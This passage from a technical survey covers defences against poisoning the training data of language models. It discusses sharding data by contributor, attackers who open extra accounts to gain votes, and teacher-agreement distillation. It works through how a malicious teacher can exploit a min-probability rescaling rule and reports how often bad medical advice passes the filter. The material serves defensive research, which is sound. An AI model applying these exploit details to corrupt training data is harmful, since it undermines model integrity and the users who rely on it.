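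Wu and colleagues use the same idea when they keep every step of a recording in one shard, and Cao and colleagues do the same when they sample whole clients. The only new requirement is that a contributor's shard must not depend on what anyone else contributes.

Putting all of a contributor's documents in the same shard can greatly reduce the number of models the defender needs. If all 250 documents in a pre-training attack come from one contributor, three models in unanimous agreement are enough to survive it. But the defender must know who wrote each document, and web addresses don't reliably show this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studies attackers who post in public discussions, where one person can add text to many websites owned by others. Sorting by website would spread that person's posts over many shards. Thousands of honest people may also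 write on one large site, and a single malicious writer among them would make the site's whole shard suspect.

Large contributors also make the shards uneven. If a single supplier provides 30% of the data, all of it has to go into one shard, because splitting it would let the supplier influence several models' votes. The other models then have to share the remaining 70%. The defender can discard part of the supplier's data to even out the shards, or check the supplier carefully and treat its data as clean.

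An attacker can also get several votes by opening extra accounts, so the protection a given radius provides depends on how hard it is to open one. A radius of seventeen accounts may give strong protection if each account belongs to a company with a signed contract, but almost none if each needs only an email address.

### Agreement between suppliers

Narang and colleagues train a final model (the student) on what the suppliers' separate models (the teachers) agree on. They assume that a malicious supplier may corrupt every example it provides, and their evidence for the method comes from tests. They also prove a lemma, but it explains why a simpler alternative fails, which is to keep the student close to all the teachers on average. If one of two teachers raises the probability of a token from 1% to 21% and the other leaves it at 1%, a plain average still raises it to 11%. The lemma doesn't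 limit what a malicious supplier can do to the method they use instead.

One of their rules gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. An attacker who knows the rule can exploit the rescaling. Suppose an honest teacher gives "Yes" 98%, "No" 1% and all other tokens a combined 1%, while a malicious teacher gives "No" 99.99%. The lowest figure for "No" is then 1%, and the lowest figures for all other tokens add up to at most 0.01%. After rescaling, "No" has a probability of about 99%.

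A second rule is safer. It changes a token's probability from the original model's value only if all the teachers move it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. Before rescaling, every token's value must therefore lie between those of the original model and any honest teacher. If d is the total variation distance between those two models, the final probability of a harmful token H is at most

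(the larger of the two models' probabilities for H) / (1 − d).

If the probability is 0.1% in both models and d = 0.3, the limit is 0.14%. This holds even if only one teacher is honest, but it covers only the next token and assumes that the original model is clean. If a malicious supplier doesn't teach something useful, that alone can stop the others from teaching it. The limit also does not extend to the student, which learns from whole generated answers, and no one has bounded how it may respond to them.

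Requiring agreement from only some of the teachers prevents a single supplier from blocking useful changes, but makes it easier for several bad suppliers to succeed. Narang and colleagues tested this with four teachers, some of which had learned to give bad medical advice. When three teachers had to agree, 1 of 80 answers contained bad advice with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three. They did not test suppliers that adapt their data to exploit this rule, and they warn that one actor posing as several suppliers could create the agreement on which the method relies.
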